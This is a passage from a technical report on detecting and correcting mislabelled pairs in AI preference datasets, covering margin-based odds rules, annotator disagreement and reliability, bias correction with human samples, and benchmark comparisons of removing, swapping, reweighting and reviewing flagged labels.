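In most datasets far fewer than half of the labels are reversed, so a flag needs stronger evidence. Take 1,000 pairs with a margin of 2.2, at which an unreversed label favours the stronger response 90% of the time. If 10% of the labels are reversed, 90 of the 900 unreversed labels contradict the margin, and so do 90 of the 100 reversed ones. A label that contradicts the margin is therefore as likely to be unreversed as reversed. For an error rate e,

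odds that a contradicting label is reversed = e / (1 − e) × exp(|d|)

The table gives the same result as a probability:

| Labels reversed | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Margin 3 | Margin 4 | Margin at which a flag is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 51% | 74% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% | 93% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% | 96% | 0.8 |

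If 10% of labels are reversed and a detector flags a label only when that label is more likely to be wrong than right, the detector will flag nothing below a margin of 2.2. It will therefore miss every reversed label on closer pairs.

The rule assumes the same error rate at every margin. In the earlier example, the 2% error rate on clear-cut pairs gives a break-even margin of 3.9, and the 24% rate on close pairs gives one of 1.2. A single threshold between these values is too low for the clear-cut pairs and too high for the close ones.

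The rule also depends on the true margin, which a reward model trained on the faulty labels underestimates. If 10% of labels are reversed at random, 10% of the recorded labels contradict the annotators' shared preference even where they all agree. A reward model perfectly calibrated to these labels would never give a gap above 2.2, and on its compressed scale the break-even point is about 1.5. Real reward models can also be overconfident. If a model gives a gap of 4 where the true margin is 2, the chance that the flag is right is 45%, not the 86% that a true margin of 4 would imply.

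The scale of DPO margins is another problem. The invented pair used above to compare DPO methods has a policy margin of −60, which at β = 0.01 is only 0.6 in log-odds against the label. At a 10% error rate, the odds rule gives a 17% probability that the label is reversed, but PLC-DPO's formula gave the reversed case a weight of 99%. PLC-DPO divides the margins by their spread, which discards the scale that the odds rule relies on. The raw margin may be too small after a short training run, but the 99% still shouldn't be read as a probability.

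One experiment gives good reason not to treat a model's confidence as a margin. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 others. Keeping only the probe's confident labels raised precision slightly, when it should have raised it considerably if confidence tracked the true margin. On Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, the mistakes were concentrated in pairs whose responses were similar in length. Galatolo and Beloucif also checked the most confident mistakes by hand, which are the pairs a detector would flag first, and found no consistent pattern.

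The probe matched only about 58 to 62% of the labels in Anthropic-HH. Galatolo and Beloucif consider this close to the ceiling because annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time. But if each annotator is right about 75% of the time, as estimated earlier, a perfect predictor would match about 75% of the labels. The probe was weak, and a stronger model's confidence might be more useful.

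### Honest labels that contradict the margin

The odds rule counts 90 of the 180 contradicting labels in the example as unreversed. But if the margin follows the labelling guidelines, all 180 mark the worse response as better, so all are reversed by this report's definition. The counts differ because the Bradley-Terry formula assigns a nonzero probability to labels that favour the weaker response, and whether those labels are mistakes depends on what that probability means.

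*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) interprets it as the share of the population that prefers a response, and treats each label as a random draw from that population. The 90 contrary labels then come from people with a different preference, who would probably give the same answer if asked again. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) instead gives each annotator their own reward function and treats a label as a random sample of that person's preference. On this reading, the same person sometimes chooses differently when asked again, so the contrary labels look more like slips.

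Asking the same annotators twice would help to distinguish the two cases. Stable answers suggest a difference of preference, which is an error only if the guidelines determine the answer, while unstable answers suggest slips or a near tie. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a third possibility, that some annotators have no underlying preference about a pair and answer only because the task requires it.

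The Bradley-Terry model may not fit the preferences of a mixed population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls the model correctly specified only if each response can be given a single score so that the differences between scores reproduce the preference probabilities. When groups have opposite tastes, such scores may not exist, and the fitted margin is then wrong for some pairs however much data the model has.

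Swapping every contradicting label would also distort the reward model. In the example, the 90 honest contrary labels keep the margin at 2.2. Once all 1,000 labels favour the same response, training can keep reducing the loss by increasing the margin, and the model's predicted preference becomes stronger than the annotators' was.

### Disagreement and minority views

The reward gap might at least be expected to identify disputed pairs, since a model trained on conflicting opinions should give them a gap near zero. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They ranked pairs from the smallest reward difference to the largest and measured how well this separated pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. An area under the curve of 0.5 is guessing:

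| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each response | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing at identifying pairs that annotators disagreed on, even when trained on every annotator's label. A pair can therefore have a large reward gap even though people disagree about it, and a label that contradicts the gap may be a legitimate minority view.

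The models in the last two rows predict how much opinions about a response vary. The mean-and-variance model, for example, treats a pair as disputed if the two means are close compared with the spread of opinion about each response. Training them requires several labels per pair, but the trained models can score pairs that have only one. The improvement is modest, and an area of about 0.6 is too low to sort pairs reliably.

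LLM judges are no better at recognising disputes. On MultiPref, the judge tested by Zhang and colleagues chose a winner in 73.8% of the disputed pairs and 73.1% of the high-agreement pairs. Where annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. If the labels were evenly split, a detector based on this judge would flag those favouring refusal almost four times as often as those favouring compliance.

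Filtering by consensus can therefore remove a group's preferences from the data. Galatolo and Beloucif suspect that models aligned to mainstream preferences are particularly bad at judging other people's preferences. They grouped conversations in PRISM, whose users come from many countries, by the user's location and age. A pretrained model's activations had distinct centres for chosen and rejected responses, but after the usual fine-tuning the gap between the centres was much smaller or had disappeared. They illustrate this with plots of a model with only 1 billion parameters, which give a reason for caution but do not measure how often judges fail.

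Filtering can also remove difficult pairs that have a right answer. If most annotators misjudge a proof, the few correct labels contradict the majority and may be removed, even though the model could learn the most from them.

One reply is that disputed pairs make poor training data anyway. A single label on a pair that splits annotators evenly is close to random, so it adds noise and little information. Experiments with reward models support this. Wang and colleagues' slices with gaps near zero produced models no better than guessing, and Zhang, Jing and colleagues' ambiguous pairs produced the worst helpfulness results.

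This is a good argument for removing evenly divided pairs, but a detector that flags negative gaps removes only the minority's labels. If 70% of annotators prefer detailed answers to a type of question and 30% prefer short ones, the detector removes the 30%, and the remaining labels are unanimous. This gives the model false evidence that everyone agrees, whereas removing the whole group of pairs would leave it without evidence on the question. The argument also doesn't apply to the difficult proof, where the minority's labels are correct.

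### Errors that most annotators share

If most annotators favour long answers regardless of quality, reward-gap ranking flags the careful annotators' labels, as in the earlier example of a model whose only feature is length. More data of the same kind only makes the estimate of the wrong margin more precise.

Errors can go undetected even when they are a minority of all labels. Suppose the more flattering response is also the better one in 80% of pairs, and annotators always choose the more flattering one. Then 20% of the labels are reversed, but a model that learns to reward flattery scores the chosen response higher in every pair, so no label is flagged. RW-DPO has the same problem, because it tends to stay close to a pattern that DPO learned during the warm-up.

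In simulations, Luo and colleagues tied label reversals, at rates of 10 to 40%, to a feature unrelated to the true preference and measured the angle between the learned and true preferences. The angle averaged 0.59 radians for DPO and 0.57 for RW-DPO, the best of the methods compared, but 0.15 for a model trained on the correct labels. Correcting suspicious labels closed very little of this gap.

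Outside judges and trusted sets can expose a bias shared by the annotators only if they are free of it. If they aren't, detecting the bias requires information that a single label per pair doesn't contain.

### Repeated labels and annotator identities

Repeated labels for the same pair, like votes from several judges, correct only independent mistakes. If each annotator has a 20% chance of misjudging a pair, the majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time. But if 70% of annotators choose the wrong response to a certain kind of question, the majority of five is wrong 84% of the time.

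Recording who made each label provides further evidence without extra labels. Crowd-BT (Chen et al., 2013) uses the same formula as RW-DPO but gives a reliability weight to each annotator instead of each pair. The weight is the probability that a label matches the true preference. One label is too little to estimate a pair's weight reliably, but an annotator may have labelled hundreds of pairs.

Suppose a careful annotator with a weight of 0.98 and a careless one with a weight of 0.6 each label 200 pairs with a margin of 2. The careful annotator should choose the stronger response in about 87% of pairs and the careless one in about 58%, a difference far too large to be chance. Using each annotator's error rate, the odds rule gives a 13% probability that a label contradicting a margin of 2 is reversed if it comes from the careful annotator, and 83% if it comes from the careless one. The score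 is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing which annotator gave the label.

An annotator with a weight near 0 may have misread the task and answered backwards. The title of *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a paper on learning from several experts, refers to trusting annotators with weights near 1, not trusting those near 0.5, and flipping the answers of those near 0.

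Crowd-BT assumes that careless annotators reverse clear-cut labels as often as close ones. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares it with models that instead give each annotator a precision. In these models, an annotator with fairly low precision chooses almost at random on close pairs but is still mostly right on clear ones, which seems more realistic.

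*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a related idea to language-model training, with ties as a separate category. Its method alternates between estimating the true preference for each pair and estimating how often each annotator gives each answer for each possible true preference. An annotator's reliability is their share of correct answers in each category, averaged across the categories. According to the paper, this avoids penalising people who received many ambiguous pairs. The tie category should help, but someone who received many close pairs that weren't quite ties could still look less reliable than they are.

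All of these methods weight annotators largely by how much they agree with the others. If seven out of ten annotators favour longer responses, the three careful ones get low weights, and the method strengthens the bias.

Detection methods can also treat a consistent preference as unreliability. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a few examples from each annotator in the Community dataset to learn separate preference weights, which improved predictions of the annotators' other choices. Random mistakes would not be predictable in this way, so at least some differences between annotators reflect real preferences.

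Another obstacle is that public datasets often leave out each annotator's label. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had several annotators per pair, but only the combined labels were available until Zhang and colleagues released the individual ones for their study.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

A bias can also be removed from training without finding the labels it affected. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, developed a version of DPO for large datasets labelled by an LLM judge. It works as follows:

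1. The judge labels the large dataset.
2. People label a smaller set of pairs, and the judge labels those too.
3. For every pair in the smaller set, compute the DPO loss with the judge's label and subtract the loss with the human label. The average estimates how much the judge's bias changes the loss.
4. Subtract this average from the loss on the large dataset, and train on the result.

If the responses in the two sets come from different models, each pair in the smaller set also gets a weight. The weight is higher if the model that generated the responses in the large dataset is more likely to produce the pair's responses.

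Suppose the judge chooses the longer response in 70% of pairs and people choose it in 55%. In a mix of 10,000 judge labels and 500 human labels, the longer response is preferred 69.3% of the time, so the human labels have almost no effect. If the judge and people choose the longer response at these same rates in the 500 pairs, the correction subtracts the full 15-point difference. A model whose only feature is length would then learn the human preference of 55%.

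Xia and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, and report results close to those of a model trained entirely on human labels. The method is well suited to a bias that affects the whole dataset, because a few hundred pairs are enough to measure it. If the judge and people disagree on 25% of 500 pairs, the standard error of the 15-point difference is about 2 points. A bias limited to medical questions is much harder to correct if the sample contains only ten of them.

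The method doesn't identify which labels are reversed, so it can't replace a detector when the aim is to repair the dataset. It also assumes the human sample is correct. If the people in the sample also reward length or flattery, the correction moves the model towards their bias.

### Describing in words what a dataset rewards

People can often recognise a bad habit once someone names it, even though they would never find it by reading random pairs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles from preference data so that people can check them for bias. Movva and colleagues look for such patterns without deciding in advance which ones to test:

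1. Convert both responses of each pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that describes each difference with a few active features, here about 4 out of 32.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it what distinguishes the responses. Keep the description only if it also predicts the feature's values in other pairs.
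4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

In data from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, refusing the user's request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic-HH, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. The two datasets therefore favour opposite responses to harmful requests. A reward model trained on both could learn the preference of the larger dataset and flag correct labels in the other as errors.

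A developer can use a description such as "refuses user's request" to choose which pairs to examine, but not every label in the group is wrong, because many refusals are unnecessary. When Movva and colleagues re-labelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, the resulting model's safety score on RewardBench 2 rose by 37%, without a loss of overall performance. An ordinary reward-gap ranking would probably have missed many of these labels, because they agreed with the strongest preference the researchers report for this dataset.

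The features capture much, but not all, of the preferences in the labels. On average, they achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing. In the Community dataset, at least one of a pair's active features matched the annotator's explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The method detects factual errors poorly. Embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues removed questions with objective answers, such as mathematics and programming. Their estimates are correlations, so annotators may be reacting to something that accompanies a feature rather than to the feature itself. The analysis also holds length constant, so anyone looking for a length bias has to remove that control. If both responses in every pair are equally flattering, the labels cannot show whether annotators prefer flattery.

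In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct such descriptions. A language model gives reasons for choosing each option, and the method condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as how private an action is. After each choice, the participant sees what the preference model has inferred and can remove or change it. These corrections give the model information that the choice alone doesn't contain. For example, someone who picked a long answer can say that its length didn't affect their choice.

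In two pre-registered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films, these edits improved predictions of held-out choices. The method may work less well on preference data for language models. Neither experiment used language-model responses, and the dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between such responses, compared with about 14 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

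The participants were also the best authority on their own taste in films, while an annotator is supposed to follow guidelines. An annotator who likes being flattered may sincerely confirm that preference, and the label would still be wrong. Editing can therefore expose accidental inferences, but someone who knows the guidelines still has to decide which confirmed preferences the model should learn.

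## What to do with flagged pairs

A developer can remove a flagged pair, swap its label, give it less weight in training, or ask a person to decide. The best choice depends mainly on the detector's precision, because each option affects wrongly flagged pairs differently.

### When a swap is worth it

Swapping a reversed label corrects it, while swapping a correct label creates a new error. If a detector flags n pairs with precision p, swapping all of them changes the number of correct labels by

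pn − (1 − p)n = (2p − 1)n

This is positive only if precision is above one half. Removal is more forgiving. The table below uses the two invented datasets of 1,000 pairs that introduced precision and recall. The detector has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% in both, and the table gives the number of wrong labels that remain:

| | Flags ignored | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged pairs swapped |
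|---|---|---|---|
| 200 reversed labels, precision 75% | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 80 of 840 (9.5%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| 40 reversed labels, precision 33% | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 16 of 928 (1.7%) | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) |

Removing flagged pairs lowers the error rate whenever they are wrong more often than the average pair, so it helps even at a precision of 33%. But it also discards correct pairs. In the second dataset, the developer loses 48 correct pairs to remove 24 wrong ones.

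Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong label does. If a correct label is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −h and the precision is p, the average flagged pair is worth (1 − p) − hp if kept, p − h(1 − p) if swapped and 0 if removed. Swapping is best if p is above both h / (1 + h) and one half, keeping is best if p is below both 1 / (1 + h) and one half, and removal is best if p is between 1 / (1 + h) and h / (1 + h) and h is above 1. With h = 1, both thresholds are one half, and removal is never better than both alternatives. With h = 2, which is plausible if the dataset already has many correct labels on the same subject, removal is best for any precision between 33% and 67%.

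The case for removing flagged pairs rather than swapping their labels is stronger when some pairs are defective, such as those with two harmful responses. If 40 of 100 flagged pairs have reversed labels, 30 have correct labels and 30 have two harmful responses, swapping all the labels produces a net gain of ten correct labels but leaves the harmful responses in the data.

Swapping the labels of flagged pairs improves a dataset only if precision is above 50%, and this applies to each part of a ranking as well as to the average. If precision is 80% among the 100 most suspicious pairs and 40% among the next 100, swapping all 200 gains 40 correct labels, while swapping only the first 100 gains 60. Few detectors have measured precision far above 50%. Readers agreed with 64% of the unanimous committee flags they checked and with 47 and 55 of the top 100 pairs by influence. RW-DPO's measured precision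 on a language model was at most 50%.

### Removal and swapping in PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, compares 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. For each method and dataset, they cleaned the training pairs, trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the original data in two ways. The average reward is the mean score that a separate reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, gives a model's responses. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rates the cleaned-data model's response at least as highly as the other model's.

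Eight of the methods flag pairs with GPT-4o, reward gaps, or a majority or unanimous vote of six public reward models, then remove the pairs or swap their chosen and rejected responses. Two others use only the prompts. A language model tags each prompt by its content, and the method keeps the 6,000 with the most tags or the most varied tags. The last three use instruction-following difficulty, which is the perplexity of a response given the prompt divided by its perplexity without the prompt. They use either the chosen response's score or the difference between the two responses' scores.

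The table gives the average reward, with the win-tie rate in brackets:

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.113 (49.0%) | 4.189 (67.5%) | 6.928 (73.0%) | 5.657 (47.0%) |
| GPT-4o, swap | 5.766 (57.0%) | 3.991 (58.5%) | 5.745 (62.5%) | 5.300 (51.5%) |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.333 (68.0%) | 3.889 (68.0%) | 6.482 (66.5%) | 6.534 (63.5%) |
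| Reward gap, swap | 5.248 (52.0%) | 4.114 (69.0%) | 6.125 (64.5%) | 5.207 (46.5%) |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.278 (61.5%) | 4.050 (63.0%) | 3.273 (52.5%) | 5.211 (52.0%) |
| Unanimous vote, swap | 6.842 (62.5%) | 4.020 (63.0%) | 3.201 (55.5%) | 5.371 (42.0%) |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.287 (70.5%) | 4.253 (65.0%) | 8.478 (77.0%) | 6.834 (75.0%) |
| Majority vote, swap | 7.010 (69.5%) | 4.028 (63.5%) | 3.179 (55.0%) | 5.458 (49.5%) |
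| Keep complex prompts | 6.720 (76.0%) | 4.001 (63.5%) | 7.034 (78.0%) | 6.518 (55.0%) |
| Keep diverse prompts | 6.770 (69.5%) | 3.905 (63.5%) | 7.174 (71.0%) | 6.682 (62.5%) |
| Difficulty of chosen response, remove | 3.972 (38.5%) | 3.843 (58.0%) | 6.244 (67.5%) | 5.826 (53.0%) |
| Difficulty difference, remove | 5.817 (73.0%) | 3.992 (69.0%) | 7.105 (77.0%) | 6.750 (65.0%) |
| Difficulty difference, swap | 5.327 (56.5%) | 4.065 (65.0%) | 5.228 (66.0%) | 5.496 (47.5%) |

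Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee voted against raised the average reward on all four datasets, which no other method did. Removing flagged pairs gave a higher reward than swapping their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons that used the same criterion for both. The difference is largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing the pairs the majority flagged raised the reward from 6.318 to 8.478 and swapping their labels lowered it to 3.179.

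Yeh and Li use 100 HelpSteer2 pairs they read to explain why removing flagged pairs works better than swapping their labels. Many of the 50 flagged pairs had poor prompts, while the 50 kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Swapping leaves the poor prompts in the data and reverses the flagged labels that were correct. The explanation is sensible, but they give no counts.

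New errors from swapping can't explain the result on PKU-SafeRLHF, however, because a similar loss occurred without any swaps. Removing only the pairs that all six models voted against cut the reward to 3.273, almost as low as the 3.179 from swapping. Yet removing every pair that a majority voted against, which includes all of those pairs and more, produced a large gain. Unstable training may be the cause, but the published tables give a single score per setting, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. The drop to 3.179 is therefore weak evidence against swapping.

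On Anthropic-HH, swapping the labels of pairs flagged by a majority vote raised the reward to 7.010. For pairs flagged unanimously, swapping the labels worked better than removing the pairs. We would expect this from the threshold, because the dataset has many wrong labels, which raises the precision of the flags, and a unanimous vote usually raises it further.

### How many pairs to remove

The table gives the average reward for each removal rate that Yeh and Li tested with reward-gap ranking:

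| Dataset | Original data | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.001 | 6.143 | 5.931 | 6.333 | 6.057 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.992 | 3.889 | 3.842 | 3.731 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 5.998 | 6.482 | 5.884 | 5.870 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.657 | 6.534 | 6.401 | 6.544 |

They conclude that the best removal rate is between 20 and 30%, in line with the known noise in datasets such as Anthropic-HH. These figures provide little support for that conclusion. No single rate raised the reward on more than two datasets, and on UltraFeedback every further cut lowered it. On HelpSteer2, removing the most suspicious 10% lowered the reward by 0.85, and removing the next 10% as well restored it. Chance variation between training runs seems to explain these changes better than the quality of the removed labels does.

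The main results use the rate that worked best on each dataset, so reward-gap ranking had four attempts and the committee had one. The criterion for "best" also differs between datasets. On UltraFeedback, the reported rate has the highest win-tie rate but not the highest reward, and the reverse is true on PKU-SafeRLHF. A developer choosing the rate in advance would probably get worse results.

### Other algorithms and base models

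Yeh and Li also tested majority-vote removal and the selection of complex prompts with seven alternatives to DPO. Majority-vote removal raised the average reward in 26 of 28 combinations of algorithm and dataset. In the other two, it fell from 6.920 to 4.305 with Contrastive Preference Optimization on HelpSteer2 and from 3.826 to 3.369 with KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF.

With DPO and four other base models, majority-vote removal raised the reward in 11 of 16 cases. It helped in all eight cases on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The benefit therefore depends more on the dataset than on the training algorithm.

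### Whether the gains come from finding errors

Selecting complex prompts without checking the labels did about as well as majority-vote removal on some measures. On Anthropic-HH, it cut a training set of 160,800 pairs to 6,000 prompts and raised the reward from 6.001 to 6.720. It also had the highest win-tie rate on both Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. With the seven other algorithms, it raised the reward in 22 of 28 cases, and in 12 of them it did better than majority-vote removal.

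A model may therefore improve after cleaning even if the method did not find wrong labels. The remaining pairs may have better prompts, or the model may benefit from fewer training steps, since each run made one pass over a smaller dataset. In the first stage of training, the model also learns to imitate the chosen responses, so removing pairs with bad responses can help even if their labels were right. Removing the same number of pairs at random would measure the effect of dataset size, but none of the 13 methods was tested against this control.

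There is some evidence that the committee adds more than prompt selection does. With the four other base models, selecting complex prompts raised the reward in 7 of 16 cases, while majority-vote removal raised it in 11. On Anthropic-HH with the small model phi-2, prompt selection lowered the reward from 5.626 to 4.382.

The win-tie rate is generous because it counts ties as successes. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each has a win-tie rate of 65%. On UltraFeedback, ten of the 13 methods lowered the average reward, but all ten had win-tie rates between 58 and 69%. Even the model whose reward fell to 3.179 on PKU-SafeRLHF had a win-tie rate of 55%. With 200 prompts, chance can also move the rate by six or seven points in either direction. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 prompts and report high agreement, but the rate would still count ties as successes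 even if the verdicts were accurate.

The average reward has a different weakness, because URM, the reward model that measures it, resembles those that cleaned the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists URM among the models that share a base model or training data with an earlier series, Skywork-Reward. Four of the six committee members belong to the same family. If these models favour the same kinds of response, removing pairs that go against that preference will raise the score whether or not the labels were wrong. Two other reward models largely confirmed the gains from majority-vote removal. However, one of them gave a slightly lower score on UltraFeedback, and that model comes from the same developer as a committee member.

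Shared preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Swapping the labels on pairs flagged by the majority should also raise the reward from a model with the same preferences, but it did so only on Anthropic-HH. GPT-4o used the same prompt to clean data and to judge win-tie rates, yet removing the pairs it flagged gave rates of only 49% on Anthropic-HH and 47% on HelpSteer2.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, cannot measure recall or the false positive rate, because nobody knows which labels are wrong. They propose a benchmark with partly verified labels. Until one exists, PrefCleanBench is useful for choosing how to prepare training data, but not for comparing how well detectors find errors.

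### Soft labels from preference strength

Removal and swapping treat every flagged pair alike, however weak the evidence. A gentler version of removal multiplies the pair's loss by a weight, so that a weight of 0.3 makes it count as 30% of a pair. A gentler version of swapping is a soft label, which mixes the losses for the two possible labels:

loss = −a × log sigmoid(reward gap) − (1 − a) × log sigmoid(−reward gap)

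Here a is the estimated probability that the recorded label is right. Setting a = 1 keeps the label, and a = 0 swaps it. At a = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the gap is zero, which teaches the model that both responses are equally good. That suits a near tie, but when one response is clearly superior and only the label is in doubt, it is better to give the pair little weight or remove it. Some DPO methods, such as PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, learn these weights during training.

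Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, derive a soft label from the ten reward models they trained on Anthropic-HH. They call a pair's mean gap across these models its preference strength, and set a to sigmoid(preference strength). For three of their examples this gives:

| Pair | Preference strength | a |
|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.3% |
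| Outdoor running routine | 0.0027 | 50% |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 99.99% |

The method effectively swaps the first label, treats the second pair as a tie and keeps the third label.

The loss for each pair is lowest when the new model's gap equals the preference strength, so the new model learns to reproduce the average of the ten old ones. The recorded label no longer matters at this stage, because reversing it after the ten models were trained would change the sign of the preference strength and turn a into 1 − a, and the loss would still favour the same response. The new model therefore also learns any wrong labels that the ten models memorised and any bias they shared.

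Another variant, the adaptive margin, subtracts the preference strength from the gap inside the ordinary loss. When the gap is zero, this gives the study pair a gradient weight of 0.3%, which nearly removes it. But the loss still favours the recorded label, and the weight rises to 50% if the gap falls to −5.86. In the experiments, accuracy still declined late in training, though less than with the ordinary loss.

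Wang and colleagues used the resulting reward models to train language models and had GPT-4-turbo compare them with one trained in the ordinary way. The table gives wins and losses on 100 prompts per task, and the rest were ties:

| Treatment | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the lowest-ranked pairs | 66 / 10 | 20 / 20 | 53 / 42 | 53 / 35 |
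| Adaptive margin | 22 / 6 | 21 / 21 | 65 / 25 | 49 / 36 |
| Soft labels | 69 / 7 | 24 / 16 | 64 / 28 | 61 / 34 |

Soft labels did better than swapping on all four tasks, although the difference was small on harmlessness and helpfulness. Neither treatment clearly improved helpfulness. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, the two scored almost the same, 55.3 and 55.2, against 50 for the ordinary model. The soft-label model's answers were 14% longer than the ordinary model's, which may have influenced the judge.

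They also report that the lowest 20% of pairs, once their labels were swapped, trained a reward model about as well as normal data did. But swapping every label in a slice reverses the trained model's ranking, so a validation accuracy of 40% has to become about 60%. The improvement therefore isn't independent evidence that the original labels were wrong.

### The cost of human review

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, 13% of them mislabelled, and a detector flags 10,000 pairs with a precision of 40%. At two minutes per pair and $25 an hour, reviewing the flagged pairs would take 333 hours and cost about $8,300, while reviewing the whole dataset would take 3,333 hours and cost about $83,000. Finding an error would cost an average of $2.08 among the flagged pairs, compared with $6.41 among randomly chosen pairs.

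The treatments leave the following errors:

| Treatment of the flagged tenth | Wrong labels left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flags | 13,000 of 100,000 | 13% |
| Swap | 15,000 of 100,000 | 15% |
| Remove | 9,000 of 90,000 | 10% |
| Review, no mistakes | 9,000 of 100,000 | 9% |
| Review, 16% mistakes | 10,600 of 100,000 | 10.6% |

The last row uses the error rate that the agreement between InstructGPT's labellers would imply. At that rate, review keeps 10,000 more pairs than removal but leaves a slightly higher share of wrong labels. Removal costs nothing, so a hurried review may not be worth the money.

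Reading a flagged pair also takes about as long as labelling a new one, so the developer could replace the 10,000 pairs with newly labelled ones for similar wages. Reviewing the flagged pairs is better if they cover difficult questions that are rare elsewhere in the data.

Running the detector is cheap by comparison. Yeh and Li put the cost of having GPT-4o judge all of Anthropic-HH at about $350.

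### RLTHF: people label only the hard pairs

In *RLTHF*, Xu and colleagues start with labels from a language model and use people to correct them. The method applies different treatments to different parts of one ranking:

1. GPT-4o labels a random quarter of the dataset. A reward model trains on these labels, and the pairs are ranked by reward gap.
2. The ranked gaps form a curve with two sharp bends. Pairs above the upper bend have large positive gaps, and their labels are mostly right.
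3. Pairs whose gap is at least as far below zero as the upper bend is above it get their labels swapped, without anyone reading them.
4. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking, 4% of the quarter in each round.
5. A new reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on the higher-ranked pairs. The doubtful pairs near the lower bend stay out.
6. After several rounds, the latest reward model labels the entire dataset.

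On Anthropic-HH, label accuracy rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o alone to 89.6% for a reward model that had used human labels for 6% of the dataset, about 9,700 pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the dataset. Compared with having humans label randomly chosen pairs, the gain per human label was 15.9 times as large on Anthropic-HH and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR.

An ablation over five rounds gives the accuracy without some of the components:

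| Version | Anthropic-HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition and no doubtful pairs left out | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Human labels were necessary, but they had almost no effect when the reward model trained on each one only once, alongside all the doubtful pairs. The remaining errors in a dataset can easily outweigh corrections to a few percent of it.

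These savings need qualifying, because no new annotators took part. Xu and colleagues looked up each "human" label in existing data that a model had already changed. They had trained a reward model on the original human labels, swapped every label with a negative gap (25% of Anthropic-HH and 20% of TL;DR), and treated the result as the truth in all their experiments. On Anthropic-HH, the model changed about 40,000 labels, four times as many as the simulated annotators supplied.

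The swaps removed exactly the labels that were hardest for a reward model to predict, so high accuracy on the remaining ones is easier to reach. The final reward model's 91.8% match on Anthropic-HH is therefore not evidence that the original labels contain few unpredictable errors. GPT-4o's 25.3% disagreement also appears to refer to the altered labels, so it can't be used to estimate the original error rate.

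To justify the swaps, they trained models with DPO on both versions of the labels and compared each with a model that had only learned to imitate responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged about 4,000 prompts per dataset:

| Labels used for DPO | Anthropic-HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Swapped where the gap was negative | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Produced by RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

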